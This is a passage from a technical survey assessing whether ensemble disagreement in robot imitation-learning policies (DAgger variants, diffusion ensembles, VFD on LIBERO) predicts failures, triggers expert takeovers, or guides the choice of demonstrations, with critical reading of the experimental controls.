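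Keller and colleagues tested VFD on robot failures by using it to rank starting situations within each task. The AUROC for failure was only 0.55 on LIBERO's standard starts, where much of the outcome depended on chance, but rose to 0.75 when they deliberately changed images and instructions. The ranking was useful for failures caused by visible changes, but it still put a quarter of the pairs of failures and successes in the wrong order. Shared errors, chance, and harmless novelty could each account for some of those. Telling these causes apart would require checking whether the members agreed on the wrong action in the failures that scored low.

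## Experiments in which disagreement decides when an expert takes over

If disagreement is higher in risky situations than in safe ones, a robot can use it to decide when to ask for help. The robot acts on its own while disagreement is low and hands control to an expert when disagreement passes a threshold. The expert may be a person or a controller with information that the policy lacks. Most of these experiments also add the expert's actions to the training data and retrain the policy before the next round.

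The policies used in the experiments from 2017 to 2024 are now outdated. Most were small networks trained from scratch, and several of these took a few numbers as input instead of images.

### What a takeover can show about the estimate

Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 percent of rollouts, then in 80 percent after training on 1,000 expert actions collected through takeovers triggered by disagreement. Most of that gain may come from the additional expert data. If 1,000 expert actions from takeovers at random moments raise success to 78 percent, using disagreement to time the takeovers accounts for only 2 of the 30 points.

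A fall in the number of takeovers is ambiguous, because raising the disagreement threshold reduces takeovers and a policy that has improved needs less help whatever the trigger. Success rates measured with an expert available to take over partly reflect the expert's skill.

An experiment is a better test of the uncertainty estimate if it holds the policy fixed and checks whether failures are more common when disagreement is high, or if it holds the amount of data fixed and varies only how the data are chosen. Some of the studies below include one of these comparisons, usually as a secondary result.

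### Gates built from dropout and small ensembles

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) changes how DAgger decides who acts. Ordinary DAgger flips a weighted coin at each step. DropoutDAgger draws $N$ actions $a_j$ from the learner with Monte Carlo dropout and compares them with the expert's action $a_{\text{exp}}$. The learner acts only if

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left\{\|a_{\text{exp}}-a_j\|\le\tau\right\}\ge p,$$

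which means that at least a share $p$ of its samples must lie within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action. With $p=0.6$ and ten samples, six must be close enough.

This rule also catches errors that all the samples share, which disagreement alone cannot do. If all ten samples agree on an action far from the expert's, their spread is close to zero, but the expert still takes over because none of them is within $\tau$ of the expert's action. The rule needs the expert's action at every step, so a robot working alone could not use it.

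Menda and colleagues tested DropoutDAgger on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They measured safety by the reward the learner and expert earned together, and learning by the reward the learner earned alone. Of the DAgger variants, only DropoutDAgger was as safe as leaving the expert in control throughout, and its learner improved about as fast as the others. It stayed safe when noise corrupted the learner's observations, although every learner then performed worse. In a second test, a simulated car had to leave a room using 100 noisy distance readings, and DropoutDAgger did best on both measures.

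One of the competing rules lets the learner act whenever its single predicted action is close enough to the expert's. A parameter search gave this rule a distance limit of 0.6 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.3 for DropoutDAgger, so some of DropoutDAgger's safety may come from the tighter limit.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) gives the variance a threshold of its own. An ensemble with mean action $\bar a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$ acts only if

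$$\|\bar a-a_{\text{exp}}\|^2\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma_a^2\le\chi.$$

The reasoning is that experts keep away from danger, so states missing from their demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous. The paper acknowledges that this fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must pass close to danger to finish the task. Setting $\tau$ to infinity leaves only the variance rule, and setting $\chi$ to infinity leaves only the distance rule, so the experiments could compare the two.

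The first comparison used an inverted pendulum, whose state is just an angle and an angular velocity, so the researchers could map every state in which each rule let the learner act. They trained ten networks per round and adjusted both thresholds so that each rule permitted the same share of states. Under the variance rule, the permitted states clustered around those the expert had labeled. Under the distance rule, they were scattered, because the learner's predictions in states it had not been trained on sometimes matched the expert's by chance, often in dangerous places. These maps are fairly direct evidence that ensemble variance reflects data coverage, though only for two inputs and an expert without noise.

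An appendix repeats the test with thresholds fixed in advance. In 30 repetitions of six rounds, the variance rule never let the pendulum leave the region from which the expert could recover, while both settings of the distance rule led to failures. But the variance rule also let the learner act only in a region many times smaller than the distance rule did, and never letting it act would have been just as safe. The learner still learned more under the variance rule than under the distance rule, which is more informative than the safety result.

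On HalfCheetah, an ensemble of five networks trained for seven rounds, and each round added one run of up to 100 steps. For the same loss in the combined system's reward, the variance rule produced a better learner than the distance rule. Using both thresholds made the combined system safer than either rule alone, and at one of five settings it also produced a slightly better learner. The expert labeled every state in a run regardless of who was acting, so the amount of expert data is unlikely to explain these results. However, the experiment did not include takeovers at random moments with the same frequency, so it does not show how much better the variance rule was than chance.

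Menda and colleagues chose an ensemble over dropout after comparing both with a Gaussian process. They fitted each method to eight noise-free points from $\sin(\pi x)+0.2\sin(4\pi x)$. One ensemble of ten networks was trained on squared error for 300 epochs, and another ensemble of ten, which also learned to predict its own noise, was trained for 2,400. The dropout method used a single network, also trained for 2,400 epochs. The researchers rescaled every method's standard deviations to the same total and compared the curves by eye. Both ensembles resembled the Gaussian process more closely than dropout did.

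This was a reasonable basis for choosing a method in 2018, but it is weak evidence about robots. The rescaling hides any error in the overall level of uncertainty, and the Gaussian process was only one model of the uncertainty that remains after eight data points. The simple ensemble's short training is also less of an advantage than it looks, because training ten networks for 300 epochs each takes 3,000 epochs in total.

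### Alarm levels learned from interventions and rewards

EnsembleDAgger leaves the choice of $\chi$ to the engineer. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead learns a threshold from a human driver's takeovers. The driver takes control whenever the situation looks unsafe and returns it once the car is safe again. At each takeover, the program records the ensemble's disagreement, measured as the length of the vector of variances for steering and speed. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these records, since the latest takeovers involve policies most like the final one.

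In the HG-DAgger experiment, the policy steered a simulated car around parked cars on a two-lane road. Its inputs were a few numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. HG-DAgger produced a better driver than DAgger or plain behavior cloning, but disagreement did not contribute to this result because people triggered every takeover.

The evidence about disagreement comes from a separate test of the trained policy. Kelly and colleagues started it in states below and above the learned threshold:

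| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean duration of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The researchers did not retrain the policy between the two groups, so added data cannot explain the difference. They drew both groups from the same range of positions, angles and speeds to make them comparable. But the range of positions was 12 meters wide and the road had two lanes of 3 meters each, so some starts apparently lay off the road, and a fairly crude score could have flagged those. The policy's inputs also included obstacle distances, and a simple rule based on them might have separated the groups as well.

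The researchers also checked the threshold on a policy trained with a real car and simulated obstacles. They used disagreement to divide the area ahead into safe and unsafe points and compared the result with the actual positions of the road and obstacles. Over 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible one. Slightly higher thresholds labeled dangerous areas as safe.

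Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, used trial and error to learn the uncertainty threshold at which the expert takes over. The expert was a controller that plans ahead using a model of the system, and they estimated the learner's uncertainty mainly with Monte Carlo dropout. After a disturbance, such as an unfamiliar obstacle on a simulated race track, each candidate threshold scored one point per step of learner control, plus $T$ points if the task succeeded, where $T$ is the maximum number of steps. With $T=100$, a successful handover scores 100 points if it happens immediately and 110 if it happens after ten steps. The reward is therefore highest for the latest handover that still works, which leaves little margin for a harder case.

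The learned thresholds fell between those that led to success and those that led to failure, and the expert took over in time to avoid the obstacle. But the search for these thresholds had used the same kind of disturbance, so the result does not show that they would work for other kinds. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart from camera images, uncertainty grew with the size of an added object and was extremely sensitive to its color. This suggests the estimate responded more to how unusual the image looked than to the danger. Lee and colleagues also remark that on the race track uncertainty rose far later than ideal.

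### Choosing data by uncertainty in simulated driving

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, came closest to separating the estimate from the added data. Their policy drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a camera image and the car's speed. At each step, the program drew 20 actions with dropout, sorted them into bins and computed

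$$U=\left[D\,H\,V+\lambda S\right]^2$$

for steering and throttle separately. $H$ is the entropy over the bins, $V$ is the share of samples outside the fullest bin, $S$ is the average distance from that bin, and $D$ measures how much the distribution changed since the previous step. If all 20 samples fall into one bin, $H$, $V$ and $S$ are zero and so is the score, even if the samples jumped together from hard left to hard right.

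The researchers first tested whether the score predicts infractions such as collisions. They counted an alarm as correct if an infraction followed within 3, 5 or 10 steps (3 steps last about a second). The combined score predicted infractions better than the spread of steering or throttle alone. But they tested on routes where the policy was known to do poorly, so the result does not show how many false alarms an ordinary drive would produce.

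The median score rose only slightly in new surroundings. It was 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in a new town, and 0.791 in familiar weather and 0.815 in unfamiliar weather.

Cui and colleagues then trained policies on different data sets. To a small starter set of recordings, they added either randomly chosen recordings or those with the highest total uncertainty. Twelve people also recorded new drives in which control switched at random, noise disturbed the steering, or the person took over when uncertainty was high. All the data sets were the same size except the starter set and the full set of recordings.

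| Training data | Success, training town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|
| Starter set | 41% | 24% |
| Starter set and random recordings | 52% | 34% |
| Starter set and most uncertain recordings | 68% | 51% |
| All existing recordings | 55% | 40% |
| Starter set and drives with random switching | 58% | 44% |
| Starter set and drives with steering noise | 73% | 51% |
| Starter set and drives with takeovers at high uncertainty | 74% | 61% |

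Choosing existing recordings by uncertainty rather than at random raised success by 16 to 17 points. Both sets were the same size and came from the same pool, so the gain came from the selection. Having the expert take over when uncertainty was high also beat random switching by 16 to 17 points, but in the training town it was only one point better than steering noise, which requires no uncertainty estimate. It did make data collection safer, with an infraction rate of 14 percent compared with about 20 percent for the other two methods.

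The selection may have worked simply because it favored turns, rather than because it found what the policy did not know. Median uncertainty was between 0.81 and 0.95 on turns but between 0.69 and 0.76 when the car was following a road. The uncertain recordings therefore probably contained many turns, and the benchmark tested driving at intersections. Selecting recordings by their number of turns would have been a useful control.

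### Recovery moves and a separate risk score

In the dropout experiments by Hung and colleagues, the robot arm has no expert to call. When uncertainty is high, it backs up and then continues with the actions that a second network predicts will keep uncertainty low. Before testing these recoveries, the researchers ran the policy in 800 simulated scenes and sorted the episodes into ten groups by their highest total uncertainty over 20 steps. Success rates fell as this total rose.

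This comparison uses a fixed policy, but episode length could explain part of the trend. An episode ended when the robot succeeded or after 200 steps, so failed episodes usually lasted longer and had more chances to reach a high value.

To set the threshold, Hung and colleagues assumed that an episode with a recovery would succeed as often as the average episode. Suppose 60 percent of all episodes succeed, and 5 of the 20 episodes above a candidate threshold do. Recovering in all 20 should then give $20\times0.6=12$ successes, a gain of 7. They chose the threshold with the largest gain and tested it in 100 new scenes, with these results for the larger of their two networks:

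| Policy | Pushing | Pick and place | Pick and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| With dropout, no recovery | 53% | 69% | 79% |
| Recovery by random movement | 60% | 74% | 82% |
| Recovery by moving to a random starting position | 58% | 76% | 83% |
| Recovery toward low uncertainty | 62% | 82% | 85% |

The paper's reported gain of 22 points in pick and place compares the last row with the first, and 9 of those points came from the change of network. In pushing, random movement achieved 7 of the 9 points that recovery added. The other 2 could easily be noise, since the standard errors are about 4 points. High uncertainty triggered all three kinds of recovery, so the table cannot show whether the trigger was well timed or whether the robot would have done as well by moving away at random moments, which would also have given it a second try.

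*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses estimated risk as well as disagreement to decide when a person should help, on the view that disagreement alone is not enough. A robot placing an object on a crowded shelf may be likely to knock something over even after many demonstrations of the task, while a large error in free space may do no harm. To estimate risk, the method adds a second network that predicts the chance of completing the task, discounted by how long completion will take. The person takes over if either this risk or the variance of an ensemble trained on resampled data is too high.

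The user sets both thresholds by choosing $\alpha$, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. Each threshold is set so that a share $\alpha$ of previously visited states score above it. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 10,000 such states, each score exceeds its threshold in 100 of them. Either score can trigger a takeover, so between 100 and 200 states would qualify, depending on how many exceed both thresholds. Once the person is in control, the program compares the policy's action directly with the person's instead of using ensemble variance. Control returns to the robot when that difference and the estimated risk are both low.

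With help available during execution, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in every trial of simulated peg insertion and of cable routing on a real robot, though this success rate includes whatever the person did after taking over. In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing another task, robot performance was 80 percent higher than with the next best method, and human performance was 58 percent higher. These results support adding a risk score and setting thresholds from a budget, but they do not show how much the ensemble contributed because they measure the complete system.

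### Policies that can choose between several right actions

EnsembleDAgger assumes that the expert mostly does one thing in each situation. Diffusion policies do not make that assumption, which makes disagreement between ensemble members harder to interpret. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) uses the policy's own diffusion loss, instead of comparing members, to decide when the expert takes over. That loss also rises where several actions are right, so it could be a better trigger than ensemble disagreement and still not measure what the policy does not know.

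In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) returned to real ensembles, training several diffusion policies on about 100 simulated demonstrations of inserting a surgical needle. At each decision, every policy generates a sequence of actions. The robot follows the mean of these sequences, and the largest absolute entry of their covariance matrix is the disagreement score. If a statistical test finds the score unusually high compared with those from familiar runs, the system is supposed to return control to the surgeon. In the experiments, however, it only displayed a warning and the policy carried on.

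Moving the camera to a poor angle raised the score throughout. Moving the artificial tissue before insertion often did not, because the new images resembled other starting positions in the training data and the policy could still handle them. Both results are what an epistemic estimate should produce. In the third test, the robot dropped the needle at step 8, but the warning came only at step 30. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the images had changed little because the needle was mostly hidden from the camera.

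The typical delay may be even longer, because the researchers ran the scenario 12 times and applied the test to the highest score among the runs at each step. A high score in a single run was therefore enough to trigger a warning at step 30, and the other runs may have given a warning later or not at all. The study also does not report how often the test missed failures or raised false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that the score can rise when there are several valid ways of reaching the same point, and that distinguishing this from missing knowledge may take too many samples to be practical. Averaging the policies' actions is also risky when they favor different valid paths.

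"Ensemble diffusion" can also mean drawing many samples from one network. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2026) describes EnDfuser, a driving planner that generates 128 possible trajectories from one camera and lidar reading by running the same network with different starting noise. The researchers trained three networks with different seeds, but only to average their test results. EnDfuser's uncertainty score is therefore the spread of one policy's samples, which mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

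No expert takes over in this study either. The program computes each trajectory's implied speed, and the car brakes if the variance of the speeds exceeds a threshold. Thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4 worked best. The trigger is sensitive enough that the car brakes if 3 trajectories stop and 125 continue at 5 meters per second, which gives a variance of about 0.57.

On the LAV benchmark, whose test towns were not in the training data, the braking rule raised the driving score by 1.7 percent. On the Longest6 benchmark, it reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometer, but the driving score did not improve because the car ran out of time more often. Wintel and colleagues compared thresholds on these same benchmarks, so the reported gains may be slightly too high. Braking when a few samples indicate it can be sensible even in a situation the network has learned well, for example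 when a pedestrian might or might not step into the road. The result is therefore evidence for caution in ambiguous traffic, but only weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

### Disagreement as a reward

Disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL) avoids the problem of added expert data because the expert provides nothing after the original demonstrations. Instead, the policy practices by itself and receives a reward for staying where an ensemble agrees. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested this on CarRacing, a simple driving game with camera-like images. Five policies trained on resampled demonstrations form the ensemble, which stays fixed. For an action $a$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the members' predictions, the score is

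$$u=a^\top\Sigma\,a.$$

The learner receives $+1$ if $u$ is at or below the 98th percentile of its values on the demonstrations, and $-1$ otherwise. Training alternates between reinforcement learning steps that increase this reward and ordinary behavior cloning steps.

The researchers compared a learner that draws actions from a Gaussian distribution and clips them to the permitted range with one that uses a Beta distribution, which can only produce permitted actions. In plots of the first 1,000 steps of practice, the ensemble's score for the Beta learner rarely passed the threshold, even when the car was driving badly or leaving the track. The reward was therefore almost always $+1$ and gave the learner little indication of which actions to avoid.

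The Beta learner also got worse during DRIL training. With 20 demonstrations from an expert that used a Beta distribution, it averaged 794 points after behavior cloning and 267 at the end of DRIL. When it sampled its actions, its final average was below its starting average in all four combinations of expert and number of demonstrations. The Gaussian learner ended below its starting average in one of the four.

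DRIL looks much better if the best policy from the middle of training is kept. With a single demonstration, that policy scored 61 or 112 percent more than behavior cloning's best result, depending on the expert. But Petrazzini and Antonelo chose it using the game's true score, which DRIL is designed to work without. They also trained each configuration only once, so the differences may partly be due to chance.

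The five members may all have agreed on the wrong action, but the scores could also be low because $u$ depends on the size of the learner's action, so gentle steering can hide a disagreement. If the variance in steering is 0.04 and the learner does nothing but steer, full steering with $a=1$ gives a score of 0.04, while $a=0.1$ gives 0.0004. Demonstrations with hard steering raise the threshold, and a learner that steers gently could then stay below it wherever it goes. The threshold could also simply be too high. Petrazzini and Antonelo tried larger ensembles, wider networks and other versions of the reward, but none stopped the decline. Recording the five members' predicted actions as the car left the track would show whether they made the same error or disagreed and still produced a low score.

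## Whether disagreement predicts which tasks and situations a policy fails

A more direct test than the takeover experiments is to keep the policy fixed, compute the disagreement score before the robot moves, and check whether the policy fails more often when the score is high. Römer and colleagues ran this test across tasks in their 2026 paper on flow-based policies, and Keller and colleagues replicated it in October 2026. Disagreement predicted fairly well which tasks a policy fails, largely because it reflects which tasks have demonstrations. Within a task, it predicted poorly which starting situations end in failure, except when the experimenters changed the inputs in ways that mattered.

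### Ranking tasks

Römer and colleagues used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long. Policies trained only on 30 tasks from other LIBERO suites never succeeded on these ten, so the researchers also included the demonstrations of three of them, leaving the other seven new. They then added five randomly chosen demonstrations per round for 15 rounds. In each round, they scored only the first frame of each starting situation and compared each task's average score with its success rate. Each ensemble had two members.

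The table gives the rank correlations with task success, their sign reversed so that higher is better. SmolVLA has 550 million parameters, X-VLA has 900 million, and FastWAM has 6 billion. FastWAM learns to predict future video as well as actions. The last column comes from the replication by Keller and colleagues, which used only SmolVLA.

| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM | SmolVLA, replication |
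|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| GU | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Action-L2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.56 |
| DECU | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| ACE (one policy) | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Token entropy (one policy) | 0.10 | – | – | −0.09 |
| Perplexity (one policy) | −0.04 | – | – | −0.14 |
| KV-CTX (one policy) | – | – | – | 0.77 |
| KV-DEC (one policy) | – | – | – | 0.75 |
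| Number of demonstrations | – | – | – | 0.82 |

The ranking of the ensemble scores is consistent with how they treat ordinary variation between valid actions, which VFD and GU largely exclude and Action-L2 includes. On FastWAM, Action-L2 and the entropy score ACE were higher on tasks where the policy did better, whereas a score used to monitor for failure should be higher where the policy does worse.

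VFD's correlation was lower for the larger policies. Kirsch's conjecture that differences between wide networks average out might explain this, but the three policies also differ in architecture, pretraining and success rate. FastWAM's correlation also varied a lot across three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.17. For SmolVLA, using more than two ensemble members barely changed the correlation.

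A second experiment varied only the wording of the instructions. The researchers wrote four increasingly distant rewordings of each LIBERO-Long instruction, for example replacing "stove" with "cooktop", and ran the final SmolVLA policy on the original and all four rewordings. Of the scores they compared, VFD rose most consistently as success fell. The demonstrations were the same for every wording, so VFD must respond to more than the amount of data per task. But the test was small, with only five wordings.

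### A plain count of demonstrations does as well

Keller and colleagues used the original code and trained new policies with three seeds. They scored two checkpoints per seed, one before adding any demonstrations and one after ten rounds of adding them at random, and measured success over 150 rollouts per task. The seven original scores ranked in the same order as in the original study, except that ACE and DECU had tied there. The two kernel heads, which measure how far an observation's embedding lies from those of the demonstrations, matched VFD using a single policy. The difference between KV-CTX and VFD was 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.02 to 0.09.

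They also included a reference that requires no neural network,

$$u_k=\frac{1}{1+n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of demonstrations of task $k$. A task with none gets 1 and a task with four gets 0.2. This reference averaged 0.82, slightly above every learned score, although with three seeds and ten tasks the differences from the best of them could be chance.

Much of the correlation follows from how the benchmark is built. Before the first round, the policies succeeded in 70 to 88 percent of rollouts on the three tasks with demonstrations and almost never on the other seven. Suppose a score gives the three known tasks lower values than the seven unknown ones but is otherwise random. The ranks 1 to 10 have a total squared deviation from their mean of 82.5, of which the gap between the two groups accounts for 52.5. If all seven unknown tasks have zero success, they share one rank, and the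 success ranks have a total of 54.5. The expected correlation is then

$$\frac{52.5}{\sqrt{82.5\times 54.5}}\approx 0.78.$$

At this checkpoint, VFD got 0.83 and the demonstration count got 0.94. A score can therefore do nearly as well as VFD by detecting only whether a task was in the training data.

After ten rounds, every task had some demonstrations and the test was harder. VFD fell to 0.66, GU to 0.50 and ACE to 0.15. Based on the reported averages, the figure for the count was about 0.70. The results also varied much more across seeds, with standard deviations of 0.27 for VFD and 0.40 for GU.

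The scores that followed the demonstration count most closely also predicted success best. Across nine scores, the correlation between these two properties was above 0.99 before the first round and 0.94 after the tenth. This partly supports disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because such a measure should detect a lack of data, and VFD does so without access to the count. This is also useful in practice, since a new object or a rearranged kitchen has no count to look up. But the test gives no evidence that VFD identifies tasks that remain difficult despite many demonstrations. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a task may be hard even if its first frame looks simple, for example because it involves complicated contact between objects.

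### Ranking situations within a task

A robot that already has demonstrations of a task needs to know which situations are risky within it. Keller and colleagues measured this with the failure AUROC inside each task, averaged over the tasks with mixed outcomes. After ten rounds, the results on LIBERO's 50 standard starting situations were:

- KV-DEC: 0.61, with a 95 percent interval from 0.56 to 0.66
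- KV-CTX: 0.57, from 0.50 to 0.63
- VFD: 0.55, from 0.51 to 0.60
- GU: 0.54, from 0.50 to 0.58

The entropy-based scores were at or below chance, and VFD was barely above it.

Chance in the outcomes limits how well any such score can do. Let $Y$ be 1 if a rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $p_i$ be the success probability from starting situation $i$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average of these probabilities in task $k$. The variance of outcomes then has three parts:

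$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\bar p_k)}_{\text{between tasks}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[(p_i-\bar p_k)^2\right]}_{\text{between situations}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}_{\text{between repeats}}.$$

A score computed from the first frame can explain only the first two. Keller and colleagues estimated all three from their repeated rollouts:

| Source of variance | Before new demonstrations | After ten rounds |
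|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Between situations within a task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Between repeats of one situation | about a fifth | 44% |

Before the first round, there was almost nothing to predict within a task. After ten rounds, about a third of the variance within tasks was reproducible. For example, suppose half of a task's starts succeed 79 percent of the time and the other half 21 percent. The reproducible variance is then $0.29^2\approx 0.084$, a third of the total of 0.25. Even a score that always identified the hard starts would reach an AUROC of only 0.79, because hard starts sometimes succeed and easy ones sometimes fail. If success probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives the same split, the limit would be 0.83.

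So chance can explain why no score is near 1, but it does not seem to explain a score as low as 0.55. VFD probably did not detect most of the reproducible differences between starts. In LIBERO's standard scenes, those differences may be too subtle to make two policies disagree.

VFD and the kernel heads also selected different starts. Across all tasks, the correlation between the VFD and KV-CTX rankings was 0.81 before the first round and 0.59 after the tenth, but within tasks the correlation was only about 0.26. VFD's rankings correlated much more strongly with GU's, at 0.74 to 0.78. The outcomes were too noisy to show whether the starts selected by the ensembles or by the kernel heads were more useful.

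### Handing situations to a stronger policy

To test whether predictions of failure could be acted on, Keller and colleagues tried referral, in which a second policy, the supervisor, handles the most uncertain situations from the start. The supervisor had the same architecture as the tested policy but had trained on the demonstrations of all 40 tasks. It succeeded in about 80 percent of rollouts, compared with 24 percent for the tested policy before the first round and about 50 percent after the tenth.

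Suppose the policy succeeds 20 percent of the time from one start and 80 percent from another, and the supervisor succeeds 80 percent of the time from both. If the supervisor may take one start, referring the hard one gives an average success of 80 percent, referring the easy one gives 50 percent, and choosing at random gives 65 percent. To summarize all possible referral shares $q$, the researchers computed

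$$\text{nAUC}=\frac{\int_0^1\left[A(q)-A_{\text{random}}(q)\right]dq}{\int_0^1\left[A_{\text{oracle}}(q)-A_{\text{random}}(q)\right]dq},$$

where $A(q)$ is the combined success rate and the oracle refers the starts with the largest observed gain first. Random referral gets 0 and the oracle gets 1.

With all tasks ranked together, VFD reached 0.48, KV-CTX 0.50, KV-DEC 0.51 and the demonstration count 0.52. The weaker policy could handle 21 percent of the situations with VFD, 30 percent with KV-DEC and 32 percent with the demonstration count, while the success rate stayed within two percentage points of the supervisor's.

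Within tasks, where the count is constant and therefore useless, VFD reached only 0.07 after ten rounds, and KV-DEC reached 0.11. Ranking the starts by how much the supervisor had gained in one earlier pair of rollouts, then testing that ranking on the other two pairs, gave 0.27. A single past result is very noisy, but it was clearly more informative than any of the scores.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

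Because LIBERO's standard starts vary so little, Keller and colleagues also made controlled changes to the images, instructions, scenes and robot state. They trained new policies on demonstrations of all ten tasks for this experiment. The first measurement concerned only detection: how often does a changed start get a higher score than an unchanged start of the same task? Over 17 changes, the mean AUROC was 0.80 for VFD, 0.81 for KV-CTX and 0.86 for KV-DEC. The averages hide large differences between changes:

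| Change to the start | VFD | KV-DEC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera image blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Arm joints offset by 0.1 radians | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| One typo in the instruction | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Workspace camera moved by 4 cm and turned by 6° | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.62 |
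| Mild noise on both cameras | 0.59 | 0.59 |

VFD detected a typo more reliably than a displaced target, even though only the displaced target changes what the robot has to do. VFD was also weak at detecting a false gripper position. The camera images look normal in that case, and the two policies may give the reported position little weight or respond to it in the same way.

In another test, the researchers made a change after 100 steps of a rollout and compared the next 50 steps with the same steps of an unchanged run. VFD's mean AUROC over 12 changes was 0.76. It was 0.90 when the target object vanished and 0.92 when the instruction switched to another task's, but only 0.63 when the new instruction told the robot not to do the task. The demonstrations contain no such instructions, so both policies may have continued the task and agreed with each other. KV-CTX, which uses the instruction's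 representation directly, scored 0.83 on that change. These figures are rough because the test used only two starts per task.

Detecting a change helps predict failure only if the change makes the policy less likely to succeed. To test this, the researchers ran the policy from ten starts per task, without changes and with each of 12 changes, and repeated every case three times. The policy succeeded in 79 percent of runs from unchanged starts and an average of 58 percent from changed ones. In this test, VFD's AUROC for predicting failure within a task was 0.75, up from 0.55 on the standard starts. KV-CTX reached 0.76 and KV-DEC 0.79.

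A few severe changes may account for most of this improvement. The policy never succeeded with a black wrist image, and succeeded in only 13 percent of rollouts with strongly paraphrased instructions and 27 percent with synonyms for the object names. If the average of 58 percent weights all 12 changes equally, success under the other nine averaged about 73 percent, not far below the unchanged starts. Now imagine a detector that raises an alarm for those three changes and nothing else. It would flag about half of all failures and 5 percent of successes, for an AUROC of roughly

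$$\frac{1+0.50-0.05}{2}\approx 0.72.$$

VFD detected all three changes with an AUROC of at least 0.92. Its score of 0.75 could therefore come from detecting a few obvious, damaging changes while providing little information about the rest. The comparison is approximate because this calculation pools all tasks, whereas the published figure is an average across tasks.

Referral within tasks also worked much better under these conditions. The supervisor had trained with the same types of change and succeeded in 71 percent of the changed cases. VFD and KV-CTX both reached an nAUC of 0.40 and KV-DEC reached 0.46, compared with 0.21 for ranking by one earlier result. Moving the camera hurt the supervisor and the original policy about equally, so referring those cases gained little even when the score was high. With the target partly hidden, the supervisor did 9 points worse than the original policy.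 The supervisor's training matters to these results, and nobody has shown that the scores would support referral for failures it was not trained to handle.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can be harmless

Dimming the lights to 80 percent did not noticeably reduce success, and neither did mild camera noise. A kernel score can still rise in such cases because it does not account for the actions.

Ensemble disagreement depends on the actions, so it should ignore changes that affect neither member's output. But actions can differ without affecting the result. Suppose a typo makes one member approach a mug along a path 2 cm to the left of the other's, and both paths end in a good grasp. VFD still rises because the velocity fields differ. The same difference in the last centimeter before the grasp could make one member miss. VFD measures the size of the difference but doesn't measure how much error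 the task tolerates.

The changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more in Keller and colleagues' tests, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79 for VFD and both kernel heads. That relationship depends on which changes the researchers chose. A set with more typos and dimmed lights and fewer black images would have made unfamiliarity look much less harmful.

### Choosing demonstrations by disagreement

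If disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, new demonstrations should help more when an engineer collects them where disagreement is high than when the engineer collects them at random. They would have no such advantage if disagreement mostly measured variation between valid actions.

Römer and colleagues tested this with a procedure called SAVE. In each round, the program averages VFD over the possible starts of each task to get a task score $U_k$. It then draws tasks with probability

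$$w_k=\frac{U_k^{\tau}}{\sum_j U_j^{\tau}}$$

and, for each task drawn, requests a demonstration from the most uncertain start. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favors uncertain tasks. If two tasks have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 50 percent at $\tau=0$, 67 percent at $\tau=1$ and 85 percent at $\tau=2.5$. The researchers also ran SAVE with other scores in place of VFD. "Visual diversity" in the table below selects starts whose images differ most from those already selected. The figures are success rates averaged over the last three rounds.

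| Selection | Push-T | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.3% | 52.6% | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| Visual diversity | 51.2% | 53.1% | 49.0% | 63.9% |
| Action-L2 | 45.0% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 71.6% |
| GU | 54.3% | 61.0% | 49.2% | 70.6% |
| VFD | 59.3% | 66.1% | 52.9% | 74.8% |

VFD gained 8 to 14 points over random choice. The most uncertain task's share of the total uncertainty also fell faster than under random choice, as expected if the new data reduce the uncertainty. However, a better correlation with success did not always mean a better choice of data. Action-L2 beat GU on X-VLA and FastWAM although its correlations there were lower, and on FastWAM its correlation had the wrong sign.

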